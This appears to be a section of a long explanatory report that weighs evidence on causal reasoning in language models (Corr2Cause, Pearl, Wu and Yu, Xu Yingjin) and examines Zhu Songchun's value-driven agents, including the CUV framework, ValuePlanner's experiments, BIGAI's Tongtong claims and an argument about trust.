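Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave the 1,162 Corr2Cause test questions to newer models that developers had trained to reason at length before answering. They used OpenAI's o3-mini and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, of which the table shows the larger. In one condition, a single prompt told the model to use the standard procedure and named its steps. In the other, the researchers split the work into four prompts:

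1. Connect every pair of variables that correlate, then remove the link between any pair that the question describes as independent.
2. Find the places where two unconnected variables both point to a third.
3. Work out the direction of as many of the remaining links as possible.
4. Judge the claim against the finished diagram.

| System | Help in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | – | 20.4 |
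| GPT-4 (2023) | The question | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | The steps, in one prompt | 64.6 |
| o3-mini (2025) | The steps, in one prompt | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Four prompts | 79.8 |
| o3-mini (2025) | Four prompts | 83.8 |

Models have improved since 2023, but the scores are not directly comparable. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar copied GPT-4's score from the original paper and did not test GPT-4 with the new prompts, so the gain reflects both better models and more help from the prompts. The prompts cannot explain all of the gain, because a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 scored only 48.6 with the same single prompt, and other models mostly scored below 50 when earlier researchers split the procedure into eight prompts.

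A program also passed each prompt's results to the next, so people had supplied both the method and the order of work. In the four-prompt condition, o3-mini made almost no mistakes in the first two steps and lost most of its marks in the last. It could carry out a causal procedure that someone else had chosen, but the hospital's doctors would need a different ability, which is choosing the right procedure for an unfamiliar problem.

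The gain may also come from memorization. The Corr2Cause questions had been public since 2023, and Jin and colleagues had recommended them only for testing models that had not seen them. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar leave robustness for later work, so it is unclear whether rewording the questions or changing the variable letters would lower the scores again. Both models date from early 2025, and developers have since released several stronger generations.

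Corr2Cause gives a model all the observations and allows no experiments. The games in ARC-AGI-3 instead reward intervention, which Pearl calls "doing", and GPT-6 Astra's success at them shows that a system built from a language model can learn rules this way.

ARC-AGI-3 grew out of ARC, a 2019 collection of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few examples. Ma and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 11.9 per cent of a text version. This score cannot be compared with Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, because the original puzzles involve no actions.

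The games are also easier than the hospital case because the player alone decides which key to press, so no factor like severity can influence both the choice and the result. A system could excel at experiments and still misread records of other people's decisions, which are often all that a doctor or an economist has.

Language models did very badly at the button puzzle in *TongSIM*, which suggests that they reason poorly about causes. But they had to control a simulated body, so their scores do not show whether they would have found the causes with a keyboard.

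### Wu and Yu on what GPT-4 refuted

Wu and Yu write that they agreed with Pearl in 2018 but now think GPT-4 disproved his criticism. GPT-4 was trained on text and had no causal inference engine, yet it answered questions about doing and imagining, which Pearl had said such a system could not do. They report that Pearl conceded in a September 2023 interview that his earlier view of the three levels had been mistaken.

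Their evidence comes from Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI. GPT-4 scored 97 per cent on identifying which of two things causes the other, 92 per cent on questions about what would have happened otherwise, and 86 per cent on identifying necessary and sufficient causes in a described situation. Wu and Yu say in a note that these scores come from question-and-answer tests, and that the models had yet to achieve much in practical use.

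GPT-4 scored 97 per cent on one causal test and close to guesswork on another. The gap comes from how the tests name their variables. A question about altitude and temperature uses words that countless texts relate to each other, whereas Corr2Cause uses only letters such as A and B. Zhu's group cited the low score, and Wu and Yu cited the high one. Together the scores suggest that the GPT-4 of 2023 could identify many familiar causes but was poor at inferring causes from correlations alone.

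Wu and Yu explain the good score in much the same way. Pearl's opponents were statisticians who thought that numbers contained all the answers, whereas language models learn from writing. Writing is full of causal knowledge from every level, because the people who wrote it had run experiments, given explanations and argued about blame. A model still reads it by tracking patterns, but GPT-4's success does not contradict Pearl's mathematics. A medical textbook may state the effect of the drug outright, even though a table of recoveries does not contain it.

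They still think causal engines are useful, because a language model's knowledge goes no further than intuition, and a hospital deciding whether a drug adds ten points or takes away fourteen needs data, stated assumptions and a calculation. But someone has to draw the engine's diagram, the data often fit several diagrams, and the records may omit important variables. A language model trained on a wide range of text can help by proposing diagrams, pointing out forgotten variables and criticising a researcher's draft. Most people in the field would probably accept this division of labour. It has become easier since Wu and Yu submitted their paper in June 2024, because a language model with a code interpreter can now write and run the calculation.

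Their other argument is more doubtful. They say that language models show causal ability without having it, because underneath they are still fitting curves. They appeal to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese gives perfect answers in Chinese by following written rules for shuffling symbols. Searle meant it to apply to any program. If it proves that GPT-4 lacks causal understanding, it proves the same of Pearl's engine, which also shuffles symbols according to rules, so it cannot be a reason to prefer one to the other.

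The difference between showing causal reasoning and having it matters in practice if having it means that answers change when the causes change. The hospital table could test this. Most textbooks that print such a table explain that severity misleads the reader and that the drug works. If told that the hospital had assigned the drug by lottery and that severity arose after treatment, a model that followed the causes would reverse this verdict, while one that had merely absorbed the textbook pattern would repeat it. Wu and Yu leave room for a model to pass, since they allow that causal inference may turn out to be a very abstract kind of pattern recognition, in which case showing the ability would be the same as having it.

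### Xu Yingjin on thin experience and fabrication

The journal issue that carried Wu and Yu's paper opens with a harsher critique, *Reflections on the Empiricist Assumption of Large Language Models* (Xu, 2025). Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University who also criticises language models on ethical grounds, traces their faults to a theory of knowledge that he thinks philosophy discarded long ago. He bases his argument on the work of Miki Kiyoshi (1897–1945), a Japanese philosopher who tried to combine Kant's account of imagination with American pragmatism.

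Miki accused the British empiricists, especially David Hume, of a "thin" idea of experience. For Hume, the mind receives separate impressions and copies them into ideas, which repetition then links by habit. Miki thought real experience was "thick". It involves an object as well as a mind, and it stretches over time, so that people hear a melody and not a row of notes. It also changes as people learn, so a beginner and an expert perceive the same tool differently, whereas Hume's impressions stay the same however often they recur.

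Xu's argument about language models runs as follows:

1. A token plays the part of Hume's impression, because it is a small, fixed item that the system counts.
2. The list of numbers that represents a token's meaning, known as its embedding, plays the part of Hume's idea, because training builds it up from statistics about which tokens occur near which.
3. Such a system treats all its texts alike and moves towards their average, so it cannot overturn a habit on the strength of one authoritative or surprising case.
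4. Science requires exactly this, since a law also covers situations that nobody has observed and draws sharp lines between what can and cannot happen.
5. A model therefore produces blurred averages where a law would give a definite answer, and this is an important source of its fabrications, the false statements that engineers call hallucinations.

Tang and colleagues' experiment offers some support for the claim about habits. When they swapped the names of family relations, putting "sister" where the rules meant "mother", GPT-4's accuracy in deduction fell from 90.0 to 73.4 per cent. Old associations interfered with its reasoning, as Xu would expect, but it still followed the new rules much more often than chance would predict.

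The comparison with Hume has a weaker basis, because the embedding is only the start of processing. Wu and Yu describe how the network then repeatedly adjusts the embedding's numbers using the whole passage, so the same token ends up with a different representation in each sentence. This is closer to Miki's melody than to Hume's row of notes. Xu's objection fits older programs that used only a fixed table of word meanings better than it fits the systems he is writing about.

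There are other explanations of fabrication besides Xu's. A network trained to continue text will produce something plausible whether or not it has the facts, even if its concepts are as rich as Miki wants. People also invent memories and sources, despite their thick experience. If averaging were the main cause, models that can look up documents should fabricate nearly as often as models that cannot. Researchers can measure this, but Xu cites no such measurement.

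He also denies that language models are a proper technology, because their makers do not know the laws that make them work. His example is the scaling law. OpenAI's researchers estimated in 2020 that enlarging a model helps about three times as much as adding data, whereas a later DeepMind team found that the two help about equally. But both teams agreed that more of each improves the model, and such corrections are normal in a young science. Engineers also built steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat.

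Xu thinks a machine could have general intelligence if its builders began with a theory of how minds work, took a thick view of experience and knew whom the machine was meant to serve. Like Zhu, he wants a designed architecture. Huang Tiejun disagrees, and thinks engineers can grow intelligence first and find the theory afterwards.

### What a success can refute

Pearl's critique combined a mathematical result, a forecast, a description of how the systems work and a proposal for better ones. The successes of language models affect each part differently.

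The hospital table proves mathematically that observations alone do not determine what an action would do, so no test score can refute this result. The result does not cover what a system can learn from text in which other people have already stated the causes, and it applies less and less to systems that do more than observe. For example, an agent intervenes when it runs a program, sees it fail and changes one line.

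The forecast was that systems trained in this way could not answer questions about the effects of actions or about what would have happened had things been different. In 2023, GPT-4 answered such questions about familiar subjects, refuting the forecast for those subjects. The evidence is less complete for unfamiliar subjects, but o3-mini's results with letters and Astra's results with new games count against the forecast.

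The description of such systems as nothing but fitted curves is harder to test. Training could have produced a causal model even if engineers did not build one. Researchers could look for one inside a network, and in some cases one appears in the system's written output. The notes that Astra kept during the ARC-AGI-3 games are an explicit causal model of a small world, and nobody at OpenAI designed that model.

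A correct answer does not prove that the reasoning behind it was sound. Ma and colleagues reproduce GPT-4's attempt at a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4 named the right function, but its proof assumed continuity without justification and derived an equation from two others that did not imply it. Tests can catch such errors by checking the working, or by changing the causes and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. The remedy for weak evidence is therefore better tests of behaviour.

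Pearl's proposal holds up best. An engine with a visible diagram lets a doctor see and dispute the assumption behind its advice, which would be useful even if language models reasoned perfectly.

Zhu's position has the same parts as Pearl's, including a forecast, and Zhu's July 2026 forecast is about open environments. Pearl's failed after about five years. If Zhu's fails too, he could still say that the models only appear to understand causes, but he would no longer be claiming that there are particular tasks they will be unable to do.

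## Values as the source of an agent's goals

An agent that understood every cause would still need a reason to prefer one effect to another. A household robot might work out that wiping the table would make it clean, that playing a computer game would pass the time and that lying down would save its battery. If nobody tells it what to do, it cannot choose among these actions from that knowledge alone. Zhu Songchun holds that the choice must come from values, and that a system without values of its own can only wait for instructions.

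### Why an agent without instructions needs a ranking

Ma and colleagues argue that an agent that invents its own tasks needs values to make some of them worth doing. Engineers could then guide an AI through its values instead of writing out the steps of every task. An instruction to move a cup from the edge of a table covers only that cup, but an AI that values safety would also have a reason to deal with a hot iron or an open window that nobody mentioned.

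The argument is hard to deny if "values" means any ranking of outcomes, because an agent that acts without instructions, and not at random, must favour some results over others. But almost every machine has values in this sense, including a thermostat set to 20 degrees and a chess program built to reach checkmate. Zhu means a ranking that covers whatever the agent might do, forms a distinct part of the agent and develops with experience. The need for some ranking does not show that an agent needs one of this kind.

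Curiosity could be a simpler driving force. Ma and colleagues want an agent that is learning concepts to have a goal closer to a child's desire to explore than to a high score in a game. An agent that sought out whatever it could not yet predict would never run out of tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, object that exploring for information still serves objectives that somebody set in advance. They want an agent to act for the sake of what it values. For example, an agent that values stewardship would inspect and tidy a room without being asked.

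They also contrast values with needs. An agent driven by needs cleans when its cleanliness reading drops and eats when its hunger reading rises. An agent driven by values can act without such a trigger, and can decide whether to steady a wobbling vase before clearing up rubbish. The difference is one of degree, since their list of values includes bodily comfort, which is a need, and a desire for novelty, which is close to curiosity.

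### C, U and V

Zhu's general description of an agent is the CUV framework, which he set out with He and colleagues. It has three components:

- C, the cognitive architecture, consists of the modules inside the agent's mind, the connections between them and the rules by which they communicate. It includes theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and want.
- U, the set of potential functions, contains the agent's skills, such as recognising an object or planning a movement. Formally, U = {u₁, …, u_N}, where each skill u_i takes in a scene and produces an output. Every skill has parameters that change as the agent learns, and a skill counts as active only if its accuracy passes a threshold.
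- V, the set of value functions, contains the agent's urges, preferences and social affections, together with benefits to the agent or to a group. Each dimension of V stands for a human need, such as health, wealth or peace.

He and colleagues illustrate how the components work together with a hungry agent in a kitchen:

1. A value selector takes V and a profile of the agent and picks the dimensions that matter now, in this case food. A very diligent agent might pick responsibility and finish its work before eating.
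2. A skill selector picks skills that serve those values, such as spotting ingredients, reading a recipe and walking to the fridge.
3. The agent uses these skills to draw a parse graph, a diagram of the things in the scene and the relations between them, such as a stove that heats a pot.
4. The agent draws further graphs of future scenes that would raise the selected values, such as one with a cooked meal and another with reheated leftovers. The path from the present graph to a future one is a task.
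5. The agent acts, and the result helps it to improve its skills and adjust both selectors.

Values come in three levels. V₀ covers the agent's own interests, such as health, safety, pleasure and cleanliness. V₊ covers dealings between individuals, including privacy, reputation and responsibility, and V₊₊ covers collective values such as democracy and the rule of law. He and colleagues expect an agent to reach each level once it has sufficiently met the needs at lower levels, and they sort skills into matching levels. People often break this order, as when a parent goes hungry to feed a child. The agent's profile can represent such a parent, but the hierarchy predicts less as the profile has to account for more exceptions.

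A "Tong Agent", in He and colleagues' terms, is one that reaches the human level in all three components. They also ask where its growth would end, and call this the "stopping problem" after Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever finish running. The term does not refer to whether people can switch the agent off.

The CUV framework can describe a very wide range of systems. He and colleagues say that the experience of any intelligent agent traces a path through the CUV space, and that the module that draws parse graphs can be any complex class of function, including a neural network. A language-model agent could be described in the same way, with its abilities as U, its leanings from training as V, and the network and the loop that connects it to tools as C. The framework therefore does not by itself imply that language models will fail. It does highlight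 two features that such an agent may lack, a value system separable from its skills and values that grow while it acts.

### Rewards, instructions and ratings

Language models already respond to several signals that resemble values. The four differ in what they rank and where they come from:

| | What it ranks | Where it comes from | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Outcomes in any situation | The agent's profile and experience | Health matters more than comfort |
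| Reward | Results within a task | Whoever defines the task | Even slices score higher than ragged ones |
| Instruction | One goal above others, until the agent achieves it | The user | Make soup |
| Preference learned from ratings | Possible answers | People who compared earlier answers | A clear recipe beats a vague one |

He and colleagues place reward after value. Once the agent has chosen a task, it looks for the way of acting that brings the largest expected sum

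Σ γᵗ r(state_t, action_t),

where r is the reward at step t and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. An agent could earn every reward for chopping and still burn the dinner, in which case it would have done well by the reward and badly by the value that made it cook.

This boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest, because He and colleagues let rewards shape the value selector. If the agent keeps getting higher rewards when it puts health first, the selector may give health more weight. Over time, whoever controls the rewards would then influence the values.

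An instruction ends when the agent has carried it out, unless it is a standing order, which works much like a value.

Preferences learned from ratings sit deeper in the system. The network that learns to score answers as people would gives each one a score r, and it estimates the chance that people will prefer answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A one-point lead in score means a 73 per cent chance that a person will prefer that answer. Once developers have trained the language model on these scores, they no longer need the scoring network, because the model's own parameters now encode the preference.

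Such a preference ranks answers, while a value in Zhu's sense ranks states of the world. The preference also comes from many people's judgments, whereas Zhu wants values to develop through one agent's experience. But he cannot object merely that the model learned the preference from humans, because he and colleagues say that children expand their values by imitating their parents, and they also allow artificial agents to learn values from demonstrations.

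### Seven values for a household agent

Zhang and colleagues at BIGAI, Peking University and Tsinghua University implemented this idea in an agent called ValuePlanner, which they published in April 2026. Zhu was not a co-author. The agent lives alone in a simulated home in BIGAI's TongSIM environment, and nobody gives it a task.

Its values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorted human motives into ten basic values. Zhang and colleagues adapted them to make seven:

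| Value | What a high weight favours | Origin in Schwartz's list |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological security | Eating, resting, bodily comfort | Half of security |
| Environmental security | Orderly, threat-free surroundings | The other half of security |
| Hedonism | Immediate pleasure | Unchanged |
| Stimulation | Novelty, challenge, exploration | Unchanged |
| Achievement | Knowledge, competence, long projects | Unchanged |
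| Stewardship | Looking after the home and the things in it | Benevolence and conformity combined |
| Enrichment | Turning everyday activities into satisfying rituals | New, with part of self-direction |

ValuePlanner leaves out power, tradition and universalism because an agent alone in a house has nobody to dominate, no cultural community and no wider world to care for. For the same reason, it redefines benevolence, which normally means caring about other people, as care for the house. None of its values therefore concerns another person, although Zhu considers social intelligence the last barrier before general intelligence. ValuePlanner covers most of the V₀ level of the CUV framework and little of the levels above.

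Zhang and colleagues give the agent a list of weights, w, one for each value, and leave them fixed. For a run of actions τ, the total gain is

ΔV(τ) = Σ_t w·ΔV_t,

where ΔV_t lists how much step t advanced each of the seven values. The product w·ΔV_t multiplies every gain by its weight and adds the results. The gains are meant to be objective, so that two agents who tidy the same room make the same gains. Only the weights differ from one agent to another.

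For example, suppose that tidying a room gains 5 on stewardship and 3 on environmental security, while playing a game gains 6 on hedonism and 2 on stimulation. The numbers are invented for illustration. An agent has weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 on stewardship, security, hedonism and stimulation, in that order, and zero on the rest:

Tidying: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.4

Gaming: 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8

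It tidies. Another agent in the same room has weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2:

Tidying: 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8

Gaming: 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.0

It plays the game. Neither agent received an instruction, and both knew the same facts about the room.

The gains also change with circumstances. Zhang and colleagues require gains to diminish with repetition, because otherwise an agent could keep wiping a clean table forever unless someone told it to stop. If tidying a second time gained only 0.5 on stewardship and 0.3 on security, it would be worth 0.34 to the first agent, and the agent would now prefer the game at 0.8. The order of actions matters too, since reading in a dark room brings more enrichment if the agent has already switched on a lamp.

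Zhang and colleagues say that their measure scores a run that has already happened, whereas the value function in reinforcement learning estimates the future reward an agent can expect if it keeps acting as it does now. This is true, but their measure is closer to the reward itself. The product w·ΔV_t is a single number for each step, and adding these numbers over a run gives what reinforcement learning calls a return. Mathematically, ValuePlanner's values are a reward made from seven parts. They are unusually broad, since they apply to eating, reading and cleaning alike, and the agent has to decide among these activities.

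### How ValuePlanner turns values into actions

Computing the best sequence of actions from the formula would be impractical, so ValuePlanner uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to decide what to do and a conventional planning program to work out how to do it.

1. GPT-4.1 receives the weights, the agent's energy and hunger, and a complete list of the objects in the home and the facts about them. It proposes a sequence of subgoals, each of which describes a lasting result, such as a cup that contains water. The prompt forbids it to name the steps in between, such as turning on the tap, or to leave things on the floor.
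2. GPT-4.1, with a different prompt, acts as a critic. It estimates the gain on each value, asks whether another plan would score higher, and points out neglected opportunities and wasted journeys. The generator then revises the plan. This happens four times in the main version.
3. Fast Downward, the planning program, takes one subgoal at a time and searches for actions that achieve it. It has 19 kinds of action, such as walking to an object, opening a door and washing something. Each has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow.
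4. After each subgoal, GPT-4.1 reviews the rest of the plan. It repairs a subgoal that failed, or merges two so that the agent can carry two things in one trip.

Unlike a language model alone, the planning program guarantees that any plan it returns obeys the written rules. Zhang and colleagues also claim that a failure to find a plan proves that the subgoal is unreachable. That holds only if the search covers every possibility. They give Fast Downward 15 seconds per subgoal, and a search that runs out of time does not show that no plan exists.

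The guarantee also holds only within the rules the researchers wrote. They acknowledge that the agent cannot add to these rules by learning a new use for an object, such as using a bowl as a lid. The agent does not have to find anything either, since it receives the full state of the house. ValuePlanner therefore tests one part of Zhu's programme, the choice of goals, under conditions that make perception and learning unnecessary. In the CUV framework's terms, C, U and V all stay fixed, whereas He and colleagues define general intelligence as a process in which all three develop together.

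### What the tests of ValuePlanner measured

Zhang and colleagues created ten scenarios by combining five sets of weights with two starting conditions, such as rested and full or exhausted and hungry. They compared ValuePlanner with four existing methods on total gain, how well each agent's behaviour matched its weights, and how many kinds of action it used.

| Method | How it plans | Value gain | Match with weights | Kinds of action |
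|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One subgoal at a time | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.27 |
| Reflexion | One plan, repaired after failures | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | One plan, never revised | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | The best of three plans | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | One plan, criticised four times | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.07 |

ValuePlanner's gain was 43 per cent higher than that of D2A, the next-best method. However, scores varied widely, with a spread of about 7 points for ValuePlanner and 5 for D2A.

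ValuePlanner did not follow its assigned values more closely than its rivals did. A language model guessed the order of each agent's seven values from its actions alone, then compared the guess with the true order. In the simplest form of this measure, the score is the number of pairs of values in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total of 21 pairs, so 19 right and two wrong would give 0.81. Zhang and colleagues used a version that gives some pairs more weight. By this measure, ReAct, which picks one subgoal at a time, expressed its values as faithfully as ValuePlanner.

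Zhang and colleagues gave ValuePlanner and its rivals the same descriptions of the seven dimensions, and the prompts for both ReAct and ValuePlanner describe the model as a value-driven autonomous agent that should maximise its value gain. Every agent in the experiment had values, so the experiment compares ways of planning and cannot show that having values makes an agent better at choosing what to do.

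About nine-tenths of ValuePlanner's lead over D2A came from its critic. Without the critic it scored 12.42, half a point above D2A. Two rounds of criticism raised the score to 14.61, and four raised it to 17.08. The critic used the same definitions of the seven values as the scorer, and its prompt encouraged plans that served many of them. Because the score is a sum, a plan that does more useful things also tends to score higher. The final review of the plan after each subgoal did not raise the score, since ValuePlanner got 18.30 without it. The review did cut the share of failed actions from 5.13 to 2.97 per cent, and Zhang and colleagues keep it because they think it makes plans more coherent.

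GPT-5 scored each value from −10 to 10 at each step of a run, and software then applied the weights. Zhang and colleagues require that a run always get the same score, but they try to ensure this by telling the model to be consistent, which does not guarantee it.

The researchers checked the scoring with people in two studies. In the first, 13 participants saw pairs of runs from different agents and picked the one that better served each value and the one that was better overall. Their choices correlated strongly with GPT-5's scores, which supports the ranking of runs but not the exact size of the gaps between them. In the second, participants watched 16 of ValuePlanner's runs without knowing the weights and guessed the order of its values. Their guesses were much more accurate than random orderings, so observers could see something of the values in the behaviour. The second study did not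 include runs by ReAct or the other rivals, so it does not show that ValuePlanner's values were easier to recognise than theirs.

The agents' behaviour changed with their value weights and starting condition. An agent with a high weight on achievement slept first when exhausted and went straight to its projects when rested. From the same starting condition, an agent that favoured hedonism chose leisure and one that favoured stewardship cleaned. Zhang and colleagues also found that gains in stewardship and environmental security were correlated, as they expected from Schwartz's theory. But their definitions of both values mention keeping the surroundings orderly, so a scorer that followed the definitions would have produced much of that correlation anyway.

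### The language model inside the value-driven agent

Zhu presents value-driven agents as the alternative to data-driven ones. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) made common sense the goal of Zhu's "small data, big task" programme. ValuePlanner, however, gets its common sense from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI trained on a very large amount of text.

The seven weights contain very little information. Nothing in them connects stewardship with watering a plant, or environmental security with a glass near the edge of a shelf. GPT-4.1 makes those connections, estimates how much each action would advance each value, and judges whether a different plan would be better. The weights multiply these estimates, so they could not guide the agent's choices without a language model or something equally knowledgeable.

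"Value-driven" therefore describes what selects an agent's goals, while "data-driven" describes where its knowledge came from, so the same agent can be both. He and colleagues come close to accepting this. They suggest that the part of the CUV agent that draws parse graphs could combine an object detector with another neural network, both trained on large labelled datasets. This differs greatly from the "small data" approach that Zhu recommended to Yuan.

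Zhu could answer that ValuePlanner is one prototype from his institute, and that its builders used a language model because a better cognitive architecture was not yet available. But that architecture would have to supply the same knowledge as the language model. Until it exists, ValuePlanner is better evidence that language models can be a component of a general agent than that their design is wrong. Researchers could measure how much ValuePlanner depends on its language model by replacing GPT-4.1 with weaker and stronger models while keeping the weights and the planner the same. If the total gain rose steadily with the quality of the language model, progress in language models would also improve value-driven agents.

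ValuePlanner is also in tension with an earlier study in which GPT-4o invented tasks. Three of ValuePlanner's builders had worked on that study with Lu and colleagues, and it concluded that describing values in a prompt could not replace a value system that regulates goals. Yet ValuePlanner puts the values in a prompt, as did ReAct, whose behaviour matched its weights at 0.81 without a critic.

The two results do not strictly contradict each other. GPT-4o had to imitate the tasks of particular people from their questionnaire answers, whereas ValuePlanner had to maximise a score defined in the prompt. Still, the model in one study hardly responded to a personality profile, while the model in the other responded strongly to explicit weights, which suggests that the form of the instruction matters a great deal.

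### Tongtong and its age

BIGAI first showed Tongtong, its simulated child, at an exhibition in Beijing on 28 and 29 January 2024. The Star's *Award-winning AI scientist who left US for China* (2024), a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, describes a virtual girl that can assign itself tasks, show human emotion and explore its surroundings. By March 2026 Tongtong had reached version 3.0. BIGAI claims that it has the abilities of a five- or six-year-old, by standards that BIGAI's own team set.

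The ages that BIGAI and its partners have given for Tongtong do not form a scale. In 2025 Zhu said that the Tong Test put Tongtong at the level of a three- to four-year-old. *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, a feature on BIGAI's website, used the same ages to describe Tongtong's appearance rather than its ability. Peking University's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* reported in September 2025 that Tongtong had "grown" from three to six during 2024 and 2025 and could negotiate for better outcomes. The age of five or six claimed for the later version 3.0 is no higher. None of these ages comes with scores from children on the same test.

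According to the two institutions, both features appeared in *Science*. The institutions' Chinese headlines present them as the journal's reporting on a Chinese breakthrough. The earlier feature, *AI gets a mind of its own*, was very probably sponsored, because its Chinese text ends with a notice of support. The English text below it has no such notice, so readers could easily miss it. In *DeepSeek Creates Tong Tong*, a post on an American professor's blog, Tony introduced *AI gets a mind of its own* as a featured article in *Science* and wrongly credited Tongtong to DeepSeek.

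It is less clear whether the September feature was sponsored. Peking University's copy carries no notice of support, but like the earlier piece, it promotes a single research programme. The only person it quotes besides Zhu is Lü Peng, president of the Asian Social Simulation Association, whom it describes as a key collaborator. Lü and Zhu also led the team that built a virtual-reality exhibition the feature praises. Even if *Science*'s editors commissioned the article, it includes no independent assessment and no experiment with Tongtong that another group could repeat.

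Officials have also honoured Tongtong. According to a July 2026 brochure with a biography of 朱 (Zhu), Tongtong was selected as a major scientific achievement at the Zhongguancun Forum and appeared in the Beijing government's work report for 2024. These honours show that the state supports the project, but they do not measure what the agent can do.

BIGAI's own published comparisons do not fill the gap. The TongSIM tests gave no score for Tongtong, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with ValuePlanner. Outside researchers could prepare rooms and situations that BIGAI had not seen, then test Tongtong in them alongside a language model with written values and a group of five-year-olds. They could also change Tongtong's values and check whether its choices changed as expected. If its behaviour stayed much the same, its value functions would be affecting its choices less than BIGAI claims.

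Zhu plans to extend the CUV framework beyond one child. The September feature describes the Large Social Simulator, a virtual copy of Wuhan's Optics Valley district that uses anonymised data on 1.18 million people. Its designers give individuals, companies and government bodies each their own C, U and V. They hope to let social scientists repeat experiments that can't be repeated in a real city, and eventually to simulate whole civilisations. The feature does not compare the simulated district's behaviour with that of the real one, or explain how a company's values differ from those of its managers, which would matter to anyone using the simulator to test a policy.

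### Whether language models already have preferences

Zhu's description of language models as lacking values faces a more direct objection, which does not depend on anyone handing them a list of weights:

1. A value system is a ranking of outcomes that stays much the same from one situation to another and guides choices.
2. Training leaves a language model with leanings, for example towards helpful answers and against harmful requests.
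3. If these leanings are stable, the model has a value system, even though no engineer wrote it as a separate function.
4. A program that regularly asked the model what to do next would let this value system choose tasks.

Zhu can reject the first premise and insist that values must form a distinct component, as V does in the CUV framework, but he would then need to explain why the separation matters to behaviour. A person's values are not housed in a separate organ either. One natural test of whether an agent's values are its own is whether they persist when nobody restates them. A trained language model does better on this test than ValuePlanner, because its leanings remain in its parameters between conversations, whereas ValuePlanner receives its value weights again in the prompt.

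The objection depends most on whether the leanings are stable, and Lu and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that GPT-4o's were. The model favoured musical activities and rarely proposed rest or chores, whether or not it received a person's profile. Lu and colleagues took this as a failure to adopt human values, but it also looks as if the model had a taste of its own. One assignment cannot show whether the same taste would appear in a different setting.

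Researchers at BIGAI have also studied whether the values of language models are structurally aligned with those of humans, meaning whether they relate to one another in the same way. Zhang and colleagues cite a paper on this question that Yipeng Kang and others published in the 2025 proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics. In Schwartz's theory, for instance, stimulation tends to conflict with security. A model could rank outcomes consistently while connecting its values in ways that people do not. Its consistency would count against the claim that it has no values, but the difference in structure would support the worry that it has the wrong ones.

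Zhang and colleagues group this paper with others that examine the values a model already has without using them to drive an agent's behaviour. The distinction is fair, but it assumes the model has values to examine. Zhu co-authored ValueNet (2022), a dataset of human values intended for dialogue systems, so his group had already treated values as something a conversational program could learn from labelled examples.

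ValuePlanner supports the opposite view, because GPT-4.1 pursued pleasure or housework depending on the numbers in its prompt. But a model that adopts values on request may still have its own, just as an actor can play both a miser and a saint and still have a distinct character. How the model behaves when nobody assigns it a role is better evidence.

To check whether a model's preferences are stable, researchers could offer it every pair from a list of seven outcomes and see whether its choices fit a single ranking. A model that preferred tidying to reading, reading to gaming and gaming to tidying would fail, because those choices form a circle. Seven outcomes make 35 groups of three, and a system choosing at random would produce a circle in about nine of them. A model that produced almost no circles, and gave the same answers after researchers reworded the questions and reordered the options,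 would have a stable ranking, at least in its stated preferences.

Zhang and colleagues already have the means to test what GPT-4.1 does without value weights. They could run it in many simulated homes, tell it only that it may do as it likes, and have people infer the order of its values from its actions. If the inferred order stayed the same across homes, the model would already have values that could determine its goals. If the order changed with the furniture or the wording of the prompt, Zhu would have good reason to say that an agent needs a separate value system to keep its choices consistent.

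## Whether agents with built-in values would be safer

Zhu Songchun wants his agents to have values both to make them safer and to give them something to do. He made the safety argument in the Chinese science press in September 2023, in an article whose title asks whether the rapid development of AI is bound to pose a threat. Hannas and colleagues translated its main passages into English.

### The argument from trust

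Zhu's argument has five steps:

1. People fear AI mainly because they distrust large models.
2. Trust requires confidence in the other party's ability and also recognition of its values. Zhu puts values at the centre: "The core of trust between people is value identity."
3. The same is true of trust between people and machines.
4. Large models lack human emotions and values.
5. People therefore cannot safely rely on large models in fields vital to the economy and daily life, but they could rely on an agent built around human values.

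Zhu leaves step 3 unstated and words step 5 loosely, saying that safe use depends on whether a model can "understand human value orientation". Understanding people's values is easier than sharing them. A confidence trickster, for example, can understand his victims' values without sharing them. A language model that predicts how people would judge an action already has some of this understanding, so step 5 needs the stronger requirement that the machine share the values.

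The distrust in step 1 is real, but much of it concerns ability. *The Trust Construction of Large Language Models* (Hu Xiaomeng, Chen Liyuan and Liu Zhengyuan, 2024) traces distrust to false statements and fabricated content, and notes that public trust had not clearly risen despite the industry's efforts. A model that stopped making things up would regain some of that trust without acquiring any values. *The dynamics of human trust in AI from the instrumental and value perspectives* (Song Yu and Hu Xiaoran, 2026) divides trust in AI much as Zhu does, into trust in a tool and trust in its values. It proposes a questionnaire to measure both and track how they change over time. Such data could show whether values matter as much to users as Zhu supposes.

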